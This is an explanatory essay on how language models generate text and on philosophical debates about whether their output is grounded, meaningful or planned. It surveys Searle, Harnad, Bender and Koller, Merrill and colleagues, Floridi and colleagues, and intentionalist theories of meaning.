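# Meaning and planning in language model text, and what readers supply

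## How a language model writes, and what grounding and planning mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It is a neural network, which means that its behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, which learn mostly from what people have written on websites and in books. Yet their output seems to be about rivers, elections and medicines, and it often seems planned, as when an essay reaches a conclusion that its opening paragraph prepared.

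Researchers disagree about whether a language model's text has meaning and whether the model plans it. Some hold that the words mean nothing apart from what readers give them. On that view, a reader who finds more there is projecting, which means crediting the source of the text with a meaning or a plan that it does not have. Others hold that the words get meaning from the people who wrote the training text, or that the model's internal states are about the world in their own right. Researchers also disagree about whether something in the model settles where a sentence is going before the model writes that part, or whether it only looks that way to someone who has read to the end. Both disagreements are hard to follow without some idea of how a model gets from a prompt to a reply.

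### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "The swimmer sat on the river".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which can become "high" and "est". We'll assume that our prompt becomes six tokens, one per word. Every token belongs to a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

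The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. "River" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The vector at one token position in one layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "river" reflects both the word itself and the whole sentence so far.

To get the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. This gives each candidate a score (there is also a small fixed adjustment per token). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

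probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Here is how that might look with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate next token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| wall | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| boat | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| and | −1.0 | 0.01 |

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one, which here is "bank". More often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and picks "wall" about one time in nine. The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the process repeats with seven tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that under controlled conditions the calculation of the probabilities gives the same result every time, so the randomness comes from the draw.

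The model scores one token at a time. It could not score every possible sentence, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are up to 50,000^20 possible continuations of twenty tokens, which Hydari and Iqbal calculate as roughly 9.5 × 10^93. The model could still be planning, since this procedure limits what it outputs at each step but leaves open what its hidden states contain during that step.

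### How later words draw on earlier ones

Suppose the model draws "bank". The starting vector for "bank" is the same whether the word refers to money or to a river. Attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from others, determines which meaning applies.

In an attention step, the model computes three more lists of numbers from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at every position so far, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The model then averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the hidden state at "bank". If "river" gets a weight of 0.6 and "swimmer" 0.2 (also invented numbers), most of the average comes from those two words, and the hidden state shifts towards the riverside sense. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention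 heads, in parallel. One head might link pronouns to the nouns they stand for, while another gives weight to adjectives.

In the models that write text, attention runs only backwards, so no position can use words that come later. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out a second limit in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*: a head in layer 3 can use the hidden states of earlier tokens only as they stand at layer 3. The lower layers at "bank" therefore cannot use what the upper layers compute at "river", and may have to compute it again.

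An earlier calculation can thus affect a later word in two ways. It can influence which token comes next, and later calculations can then use that token. It can also affect a hidden state that later positions use through attention, which may leave no sign in the text. Anyone with the model and the text could recompute every hidden state, but the words alone are a poor guide to what the model had already computed when it produced them.

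### Where the weights come from

The adjustable numbers, or weights, start out useless, and training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model gets a stretch of real text and computes probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. This process repeats, often across trillions of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, describes the resulting model as a capable but hardly useful completion engine. It continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction.

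Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, usually begins with example prompts and good responses. People then rank the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answers they preferred. A program can also judge the answers, for instance by checking whether a piece of code runs. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward function scores the results. It is appealing because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, recognising a good output is typically easier than producing one.

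Some models learn from more than text. In a 2026 blog post looking back on their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. The companies train these models on images, language, and records of a robot's bodily states and the paths of its movements.

Distinguishing the stages matters because arguments about meaning tend to target one of them. The claim that text alone cannot connect a word to its object, for example, is about pretraining. Even if it is right, it doesn't settle whether that connection can form when people reward true answers, or when a model has to make a robot arm grasp a real cup.

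Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all a model does, or that it therefore cannot, for example, reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They object that people who draw it overlook later training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system. Both objections seem right, but they only rebut a bad argument against certain abilities. Finding out whether a given model has those abilities requires studying it.

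### What "meaning" and "grounding" cover

A friend looks out at a downpour and says "Lovely weather". The words conventionally mean that the weather is pleasant, but the friend means roughly the opposite. The thought behind the remark also has its own content, which is about the rain. Usually the three match, so nobody bothers to separate them.

With a language model, three questions about meaning have to be kept separate. For the word "bank" in the earlier sentence, the first is whether the hidden states that led to it are about the edges of rivers, or about anything beyond patterns in text. The second is whether the word on the screen means what "bank" means in English. The third is whether anybody meant anything by it. A yes to one does not force a yes to the others. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, spend half their paper on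 whether something that is not an agent, and so means nothing by its words, can still produce words that refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the internal states, and add that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

"Grounding" usually refers to whatever ties words or internal states to their meaning, but Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term.

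| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing in the world it is about | The name "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word with stored sensations and movements | "Football" with the feel of kicking and the look of a pitch |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
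| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word with each other | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark until both agree what it was about |
| Epistemic | A word with a store of recorded knowledge | MYCIN, an early medical program, looking up symptoms in its rules about blood infections |

Most of the dispute over language models concerns the first kind, referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière arrive at it by ruling out the other four, each of which only links one representation to another. Linking "football" to a remembered image of a pitch leaves open what makes the image about pitches, and linking "bachelor" to "unmarried" only connects two words. Two speakers can agree on what they are talking about only if their own thoughts and words already have some content. MYCIN's rules are more text, which must also get its meaning from somewhere. Only referential grounding connects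 representations to the things they are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may well consist entirely of their role in inferences.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind. Some philosophers disagree, because they identify a concept's meaning with its conceptual role, the pattern of its relations to other concepts. For them, relational grounding is much more central to meaning. They can point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists.

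### Maps, books and derived meaning

Derived meaning is meaning that something has only because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. The lines on a map of Paris, for example, stand for streets because a cartographer drew them for that purpose and travellers use them that way. If cracks in a plaster wall happened to match the same streets, they would not be a map until someone began to find their way by them.

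Words in a printed book also refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a biography of Shakespeare. When the author writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on page 13 of the 423rd copy of the third printing also refers to him, because a chain of causes links that copy to the author. It would still refer to him if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine copied it with nobody in the room.

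People supply the meaning of both the photocopy and the cracks in the wall, but the photocopy's meaning comes from a writer and would remain even if nobody read the copy, while the cracks' meaning comes entirely from whoever is looking at them. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the word "extrinsic" for meaning that depends on an outside interpreter, and their example is ants whose tracks happen to form words in the sand. Saying that a model's output has only derived meaning could therefore mean two different things. If the output is like a library book, a reader who takes "bank" to mean the side of a river is right and projects nothing onto the text. If it is like the ants' tracks, the reader supplies all the meaning.

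### Plans, written and unwritten

To plan, in the ordinary sense, is to represent a goal and choose steps because they lead to it. A traveller who leaves home at eight to catch the 8:15 train is planning. Her departure time depends on her goal, so she would leave later for a later train. A river often reaches the sea by an efficient route, but it doesn't plan, because nothing in it represents the sea and none of its bends exist for the sake of getting there.

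Suppose a model writes "There are two reasons. First," and continues for a few sentences. It will very probably write "Second" soon after. Its hidden states may already have represented a second reason when it wrote "two". Or they may not have, and the words "two" and "First" in the text later made "Second" likely. The finished paragraph could be identical in either case, so even a careful reader can't always tell from the text whether the model had planned a second reason.

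Some plans are written out explicitly. An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools such as web search, and many agents list their steps before they start. Hydari and Iqbal treat such a plan as a kind of output, like prose and code. The model generates it token by token, with the same random draws, which is one reason the same request can yield a different plan on another run. Once written, the plan is part of the text, and the model can draw on it through attention as it generates each later token. That doesn't establish that the plan causes the agent's later steps.

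Internal planning takes place in a model's hidden states and is not written out, so researchers have to look inside the model to find it. They ask whether an earlier hidden state represents a later word and causes the model to produce it (forward planning), and whether that word also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). The goal may be as small as a single rhyme, whereas a written plan may aim at a working piece of software, so we can infer little about one kind of planning from evidence for the other. A hidden state can also represent the word "bank" in advance without being about any river bank.

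## The argument that text alone gives no contact with things

Some philosophers and linguists think that if a model learns only from text, none of its hidden states can be about a river bank, or anything else outside language. Pretraining can teach the model that "bank" often follows "river", along with far subtler patterns, but these are all patterns among words. The model never encounters a river, and training it on more text only adds more patterns of the same kind.

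The argument doesn't depend on models making mistakes. Its best-known version is about a machine whose answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying each character only by its shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about the story, and the rules a program. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

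One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers.

This doesn't defeat the reply as clearly as Searle thinks. Its defenders can say that the memorised rules form a second system in the same head, which understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle finds this absurd. He adds that we could describe his stomach as processing information too, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. But the thought experiment only shows what the man would understand. Someone who already believes that running the right program is enough for understanding has little reason to treat the man's ignorance as decisive.

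### The dictionary and the zebra

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) turned the argument into one about learning. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. As a second language this would be very hard, though people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. As a first language, Harnad thinks, it would be impossible, because every definition would lead to more characters you couldn't read. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help, which makes the example very close to pretraining. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning within a system itself, and not only for the people who interpret it.

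Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that his target was therefore narrower than Searle's, which included neural networks. Harnad listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks, but he had in mind networks that learn from sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. The dictionary example is about what the learner has to learn from, so a language model that gets only text seems to face the same problem as a rule-following program, even though it is a neural network.

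His proposed solution includes networks with sensory input. The system first forms copies of what its senses take in, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns from feedback which features reliably separate horses from donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. "Horse" becomes its name for whatever has those features. If it learns "stripes" in the same way, it can then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes". Because "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, "zebra" is too, and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

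In December 2025 Harnad applied this account to current language models in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He cites research on dictionaries which suggests that a learner might need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly and could then learn the rest from definitions. He argues that language models don't have even those. To ground a word directly, a learner has to act on things and find out whether it did the right thing with the right kind of thing, as when someone learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by gathering them. A definition can pass on grounding only to a learner who already has some, so reading about zebras doesn't help the model either.

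A person can still learn what a zebra is from a chatbot. Harnad explains that the words in a definition need to be grounded for the learner but not for the source. Text could therefore be informative even if the system that produced it understood nothing.

Harnad describes what language models do as cheating. A machine passes Turing's test if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Turing didn't explicitly consider a machine that could draw on nearly everything people had written, and Harnad compares that text to crib notes. ChatGPT's eloquence about grounding doesn't change his mind. In an exchange printed in *Language Writ Large* (2024), it produced a paragraph on the importance of his points, and he answered "Blah Blah" and complained about the flattery.

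Harnad's test for a grounded system requires a robot that nobody could tell from a person, in what it says and in what it does with the things it talks about. This seems too demanding, because on his own account "horse" is grounded once a system can reliably pick out horses and has learned to do so by dealing with them. A toddler can do this with dogs long before she could pass for an adult. So a robot far short of human abilities might ground its first thousand words this way and learn the rest from text.

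### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, above all the intentions that people use words to express. They claim that a system trained only on form can't learn that relation.

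Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

At first A notices nothing. Most of the messages are small talk, and a reply only has to fit with what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks B what he thinks. The octopus can't follow the instructions, because it doesn't know which things are coconuts or ropes. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she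 alone gave the reply its meaning.

Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she is asking for, and no earlier reply fits. Bender and Koller conclude that A would now discover the deception, if she survived long enough to notice it.

They gave the same request to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its five answers was to hold the sticks over your head so that your heart would stop and you would feel no fear. They also gave it "Three plus five equals" to complete. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once continued with a line of dialogue.

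If A asks current chatbots about a bear and some sticks, they will typically tell her not to run, to back away slowly and make herself look large, and to use the longest stick to keep the bear at a distance. They can also find faults in a design for a catapult.

This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They reasoned that people always have new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That assumes it can do little with a new request except reuse an old reply, and current models can do much more. But these models differ from the octopus in ways that weaken them as a counterexample. They train on survival guides and engineering textbooks, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. After pretraining, chatbots also train on human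 rankings of answers. Bender and Koller exempt systems that train on data in which people have marked how one text relates to another, and these rankings seem to be similar information.

The claim that form can't teach meaning survives, because it was never about output quality. Bender and Koller illustrate this with translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without matched translations. If these became as accurate as programs that learn from matched translations, they write, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent. However, if success in the bear example isn't evidence of meaning, then failure was never much evidence against it, so their case has to rest on their view of what meaning is.

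### What a learner can get from assertions

In Bender and Koller's second example, which is easier to make precise, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that the model couldn't learn to execute a program. Critics replied that published code contains tests. A programmer might set x to 3 and then add a line asserting that x equals 3. Because programmers usually write assertions that hold, the text gives some evidence about what the code does.

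Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such assertions could take a learner. Their set-up is generous. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, as often as it likes, and the answer is always correct. It never sees the values themselves. After finitely many questions it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask anything, then receives two of these representations and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value there. In symbols, for all expressions e and e′ that make sense in a context κ:

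value of e in κ = value of e′ in κ, if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = yes

Here μ is the learner and δ is the second program. The learner succeeds only if δ is correct for every pair of expressions in every context.

The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call such languages strongly transparent. Arithmetic is an example, since 2+2 is 4 in any sum. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. If the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the searches for "2+2" and "1+3" both stop at the fifth string. The learner represents both expressions by the number five, and δ only has to check whether two numbers match.

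The method can fail when an expression's value changes with context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of toy languages based on Python. Every program defines a function, leq(), which returns True if n is less than M and False otherwise. The number n is written out in each program, so it is part of the context. M is fixed within each language but unknown to the learner, and it may be infinite. The learner's task is to tell in which programs leq() equals True.

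Suppose M is infinite. The learner makes queries about the program where n is 10 and then the one where n is 1,000, and the answer is yes both times. It has to stop eventually, so say 1,000 was the largest n it tried.

| n in the program | Value of leq() if M is infinite | Value of leq() if M is 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 2,000 | True | False |

If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. So δ would return the same result for the program where n is 2,000, and that result would be wrong for one of the two languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there is always a finite M just above the largest n that the learner tried.

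Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for natural languages, which are full of expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it", but they don't prove one. Even if it holds, it would support the argument about text less than it seems to. A learner who could run the programs and watch what they print would be stuck in the same way, since any finite number of runs is compatible with both values of M, though being told M would solve the problem. The difficulty is generalising from finitely many cases to infinitely many without ever making a mistake. If n can't exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find M or to establish that it is larger than any n that matters.

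The positive result doesn't help the other side much either. The learner learns that "2+2" and "4" go together, but not that they stand for a number. It could sort the expressions perfectly even if their values were colours. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning depends on identifying the things in the world that words refer to, a system without grounding can't, in a direct sense, understand it. Their theorems are about whether such a system could imitate understanding.

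### Grounding at second hand

Models produce many true sentences about the world, whatever the theorems imply. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) explain that models do this by circumventing the grounding problem without solving it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow or learned about it from someone who has. Their experience shapes the patterns in what they write, and a model can use those patterns without any experience of its own.

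They set this out in category theory, which here means a diagram of sets with arrows for the relations between them. A person can get from a question to a set of claims about the world by two routes. She can consult texts and interpret them, or she can write a prompt and interpret the model's output. Another arrow, for experience, runs directly from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and the person does the interpreting at the end of it.

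Floridi and colleagues use the diagram to define hallucination. A model's output is sound if every claim the reader gets from it is one she could also have got from reliable texts. Otherwise, the model has hallucinated. This definition measures agreement with a body of texts, not truth. If someone asks the payments company Klarna's customer service chatbot for help with Python, correct code counts as a failure because Klarna's documents don't support it. A false claim counts as sound if it appears in the reliable texts. They think hallucinations are inevitable because a model has no independent way to check, for example, whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Berlin.

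The mathematics makes Floridi and colleagues' position clear, but it doesn't prove that models lack contact with the world. The model's route has no experience arrow because they left it out, mainly because they think the model learns how people describe things and not how things are. Someone who thought that learning from descriptions was a kind of contact could add an arrow for it without changing the definition of hallucination. Harnad agrees that models have no grounding, but he objects to the word "circumvent" because he thinks models have only found a way round Turing's test.

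### From "only text" to "no contact"

A model trained on text is still causally connected to the world. People are more likely to write about a flood in a town when there has been one, so floods affect the text, which affects the model's weights. Likewise, someone in a windowless room who reads a log of barometer readings is in indirect contact with the air pressure outside. Floridi and colleagues accept that text reflects the world in this way, but say the model's link to the world is parasitic on the people who wrote the text.

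The model's link to things runs through other people, but so does the log reader's link to the air pressure. A better reply is that she already knows what air pressure is, while the model has nothing comparable to start from. This is the same problem as in Harnad's dictionary example. The argument therefore needs a more specific premise than "no contact", namely that indirect contact can't give a system its first meanings. Whether that is right depends on what gives internal states their content, and some theories of content allow indirect causes to be enough.

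People who agree about text disagree about whether training on images or on a robot's movements would help.

| | Would images provide grounding? | Would a robot body? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No, they are only more symbols | No, for the same reason |
| Harnad | Not without the ability to act | Yes, if the robot could do everything a person can |
| Bender and Koller | Possibly, for some aspects of meaning | Possibly, if it provides evidence of what people intend |
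| Floridi and colleagues | No, they are more human-made content | Not in current robots, and open to dispute for future ones |

Searle imagines himself back in the room, which is now inside a robot. Some of the characters he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and Searle says he still understands nothing. Harnad, by contrast, thinks the senses link a horse to a learned category causally, whether or not someone inside the machine is aware of the link.

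Floridi and colleagues say that a photograph of a coffee cup is a representation that people made, and that a robot only processes data from its sensors. But the light from the cup determines the pixels, regardless of what anyone would have said about the cup. Human eyes also turn light into signals for the brain to process, so if processing signals rules out contact with the world, people have no contact with it either. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience, which is richer than sensor data, and Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain. Either answer might be right, but both would apply to a machine whatever it was trained on, so neither supports the claim that language models lack contact with things because they learn from text.

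Software agents are a harder case. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the octopus could only listen, whereas an agent can delete a file and then find that it can no longer open it. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the things outside language that words can be about, so an agent's use of files could be the kind of contact they require, even if everything it does happens inside a computer. Van Duijn and colleagues add that the results of an agent's actions mostly reach the model as text, and change its weights only if developers use them for further training. They know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how a model represents word meanings.

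## The argument that words mean nothing without a speaker's intention

Some philosophers and literary theorists think a model's sentences about rivers would mean nothing unless somebody intended to communicate something by them, even if the model had contact with rivers through cameras and a robot's arms. Without that intention, they think, there is only a row of marks that looks like a sentence.

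### Meaning something by what you do

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this kind of intention in his 1957 paper *Meaning*. Suppose you want your guests to go home. You could secretly turn off the heating, and they might leave because they were cold, but you wouldn't have told them anything. Or you could yawn loudly and look at the clock, wanting them to notice that you want them gone and to leave partly because they noticed. Grice thought that meaning something takes a communicative intention, which means that you intend to affect what your audience thinks or does, you intend them to recognise that intention, and you intend their recognising it to help bring the effect about.

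Grice was explaining what speakers mean, but he hoped to explain what words mean in the same terms. Later philosophers gave intentions a larger role, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) recount in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. David Kaplan thought that a speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered. "Racket" is two words with the same spelling, one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. If someone says "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", she has uttered whichever word she intended. If Kaplan is right and a model has no intentions, its output contains no words, let alone meaningful ones.

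### The poem on the beach

Literary theorists have argued about a similar idea since Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels published *Against Theory* in 1982. Siraganian (2021), in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, retells their main example. You are walking along a beach and see the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. You might decide that the stanzas have an author, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Or you might attribute them to erosion and other mechanical processes. In that case, Knapp and Michaels say, the marks only resemble words.

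Knapp and Michaels hold that a text's meaning is what its author meant, rather than something produced by adding intention to words. Without an author, then, there is no text. They also applied this to computers, writing that since there is no language without intention, the only real question is whether computers are capable of intentions. Siraganian thought in 2021 that the answer still seemed to be no. The journal *Critical Inquiry* returned to the essay in 2023 for a forum on AI. In *Presence in Language Learning Models*, Katz (2023) writes that if Knapp and Michaels are right, ChatGPT's texts aren't really texts, and readers who think they mean something are under a delusion.

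The critic Toril Moi objects that we immediately recognise the marks in the sand as words, and couldn't go back to seeing them as mere marks without forgetting what we had read. Siraganian replies that anyone who reads them has already treated them as intended. But treating something as intended is different from believing that it was. A walker who is sure that waves made the marks can still translate them into French, and can get the translation wrong. Knapp and Michaels could say that she is really translating Wordsworth's poem, which the marks happen to resemble. That would be harder to say if the waves had left a poem nobody had written before.

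The waves are also a poor comparison for a language model. A model produces English because it trained on English, whereas English has no effect on what a wave does to sand, so the poem would be an astonishing coincidence. Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, thinks the success of this method favours an older idea from Barthes and Foucault, that meaning belongs to a language as a shared system and not to individual minds. Leif Weatherby, interviewed by Robin Manley about his book *Language Machines* (2025), makes the related argument that language models have separated language from cognition, much as earlier structuralist theories did. Underwood adds, however, that models work better once training has taught them to distinguish their own words from the user's, so even they seem to need some notion of a speaker.

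Fluent output can't refute Knapp and Michaels, because their example already grants that unintended marks could look exactly like a great poem. Katz raises a harder problem for them, about human authors. A student who has to write in an academic style may string together phrases that sound right, mainly to finish the assignment and get a decent grade. Her teacher may find a good interpretation of the essay that she wouldn't recognise as her own. If the essay has that meaning anyway, then either meaning can differ from what the author had in mind, or it requires very little intention, perhaps only the intention to write something for someone to read.

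### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions. They conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning, because models can't plausibly have such intentions.

For the first premise, they start with sentences that people can use to say different things.

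| Sentence | What the words leave open |
|---|---|
| "A bat is stuck in the window." | Whether it is an animal or a piece of sports equipment |
| "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." | Who was wearing the glasses, and whose they were |
| "Malik is quite tall." | Whom he is tall compared with |
| "There is something in the boot." | Whether it is in a shoe or in the back of a car |

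Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal, because she intended that meaning, even though the circumstances favoured the other reading.

The sentence about the glasses most naturally means that Maya was wearing her own. But if we know that Sita can see far only with her red glasses on, we can easily hear the sentence as being about Sita. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, which is tall for his age but short for a human being. What Sita says about him is true only if she means that he is tall for a child like him. British speakers use "boot" for part of a car, so Sita's intention determines which variety of English she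 is speaking.

These cases show at most that something must determine which reading an ambiguous sentence has. It doesn't follow that a sentence with only one reading needs an intention too, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and in some of the infinitely many possible languages, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that grass is green. The conventions of English give the string its usual meaning only if English is the language in use, and they argue that this depends on the speaker. She can't make words mean whatever she likes. In Toronto, she couldn't use "boot" to tell Canadians about a car, because she would have no reason to think they'd understand. But for every word, not just those like "boot", she does have to adopt one set of conventions, which takes beliefs about what the words mean and how others will interpret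 them, as well as an intention to express something.

Something must connect a string with English rather than another possible language, but it is less clear that this has to be an intention of whatever produced the string. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson meant. So an intention further back in the chain can be enough. They deny that models preserve meaning in a similar way. People who think a model's words refer through a linguistic community have to show that models do.

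Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider "and", which might seem to have meaning without a speaker's intention. On one account, it gets its meaning from two rules. From two sentences you may infer the sentence that joins them with "and", and from the joined sentence you may infer either half. A model could follow these rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of true and false sentences. The structure amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the things it joins can be true or false, and they hold that a model's sentences can't be. But this reply assumes that the model's sentences are meaningless, so it gives no new reason to think that they are.

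### Could context or convention do the work?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's sentence about Malik's height would be indeterminate unless the model was relying on something in the user's prompt. This concession matters because chatbots nearly always answer a prompt. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the comparison. And if a prompt can settle the meaning of "tall", it is hard to see why a question about flying mammals can't settle the meaning of "bat". Sita's mistake seems to show that context doesn't settle a word's meaning when the speaker has something else in mind, but it doesn't show that context can't do so when there is no competing intention.

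Stone and Stojnić go further and deny that a speaker's intentions settle literal meaning, even when the speaker is a person. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats". She has said something false about rats, and she'll lose the point. In another of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. In both cases the words have their usual meaning, although the speaker didn't intend to convey it.

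An intentionalist can answer that both speakers at least intended to speak English, but a model may not intend even that. Stone and Stojnić compare models with chess programs. We count a chess program's output as moves because someone designed the program to conform to the rules, whether or not it intends to. They think conventions of language can apply to a chatbot's words in the same way.

Stone and Stojnić also explain which word a speaker utters, without appealing to her intention. On standard psychological models of speech, the concept a speaker wants to express activates an entry in her mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, and sometimes the wrong one is selected, as when someone says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". Stone and Stojnić hold that she has uttered the word whose entry was selected. This could explain Sita's mistake too. The entry for the animal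 produced her word, so she said something false about an animal. We can't tell from her case whether the intention or the entry determined which word she uttered, because both pick out the same word.

For pronouns, they appeal to rules about how sentences fit together. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. When the second half of a sentence runs parallel to the first, an object pronoun seems to refer to the earlier object, even when another reading would make much better sense.

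But rules of this kind don't remove every ambiguity. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" means Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the two halves are a comparison of things that happened to him. The rule settles who "him" is only once we know how the two halves are related. The sentence about the red glasses has the same problem, since it could explain how Sita managed to see Maya or describe what Maya looked like.

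In a longer reply, the surrounding text will usually settle who was wearing the glasses. If nothing does, Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right that there is no fact about it. They then conclude that the output would strictly be meaningless, which is a much bigger step. The passage would still be about one woman seeing another, so only part of what it says would be unsettled. Nobody would call a careless letter meaningless because one of its pronouns could refer to either of two people.

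### Do models lack the right intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit beliefs and intentions for meaning something, because young children speak meaningfully without the concept of a convention. Speakers don't have to be able to describe these beliefs and intentions. The second premise might look easy to defend if meaning something took explicit thoughts about conventions and audiences. Sita implicitly knows what "bat" means if she has a separate concept for each of its senses and each is linked to the word in the right way. She implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

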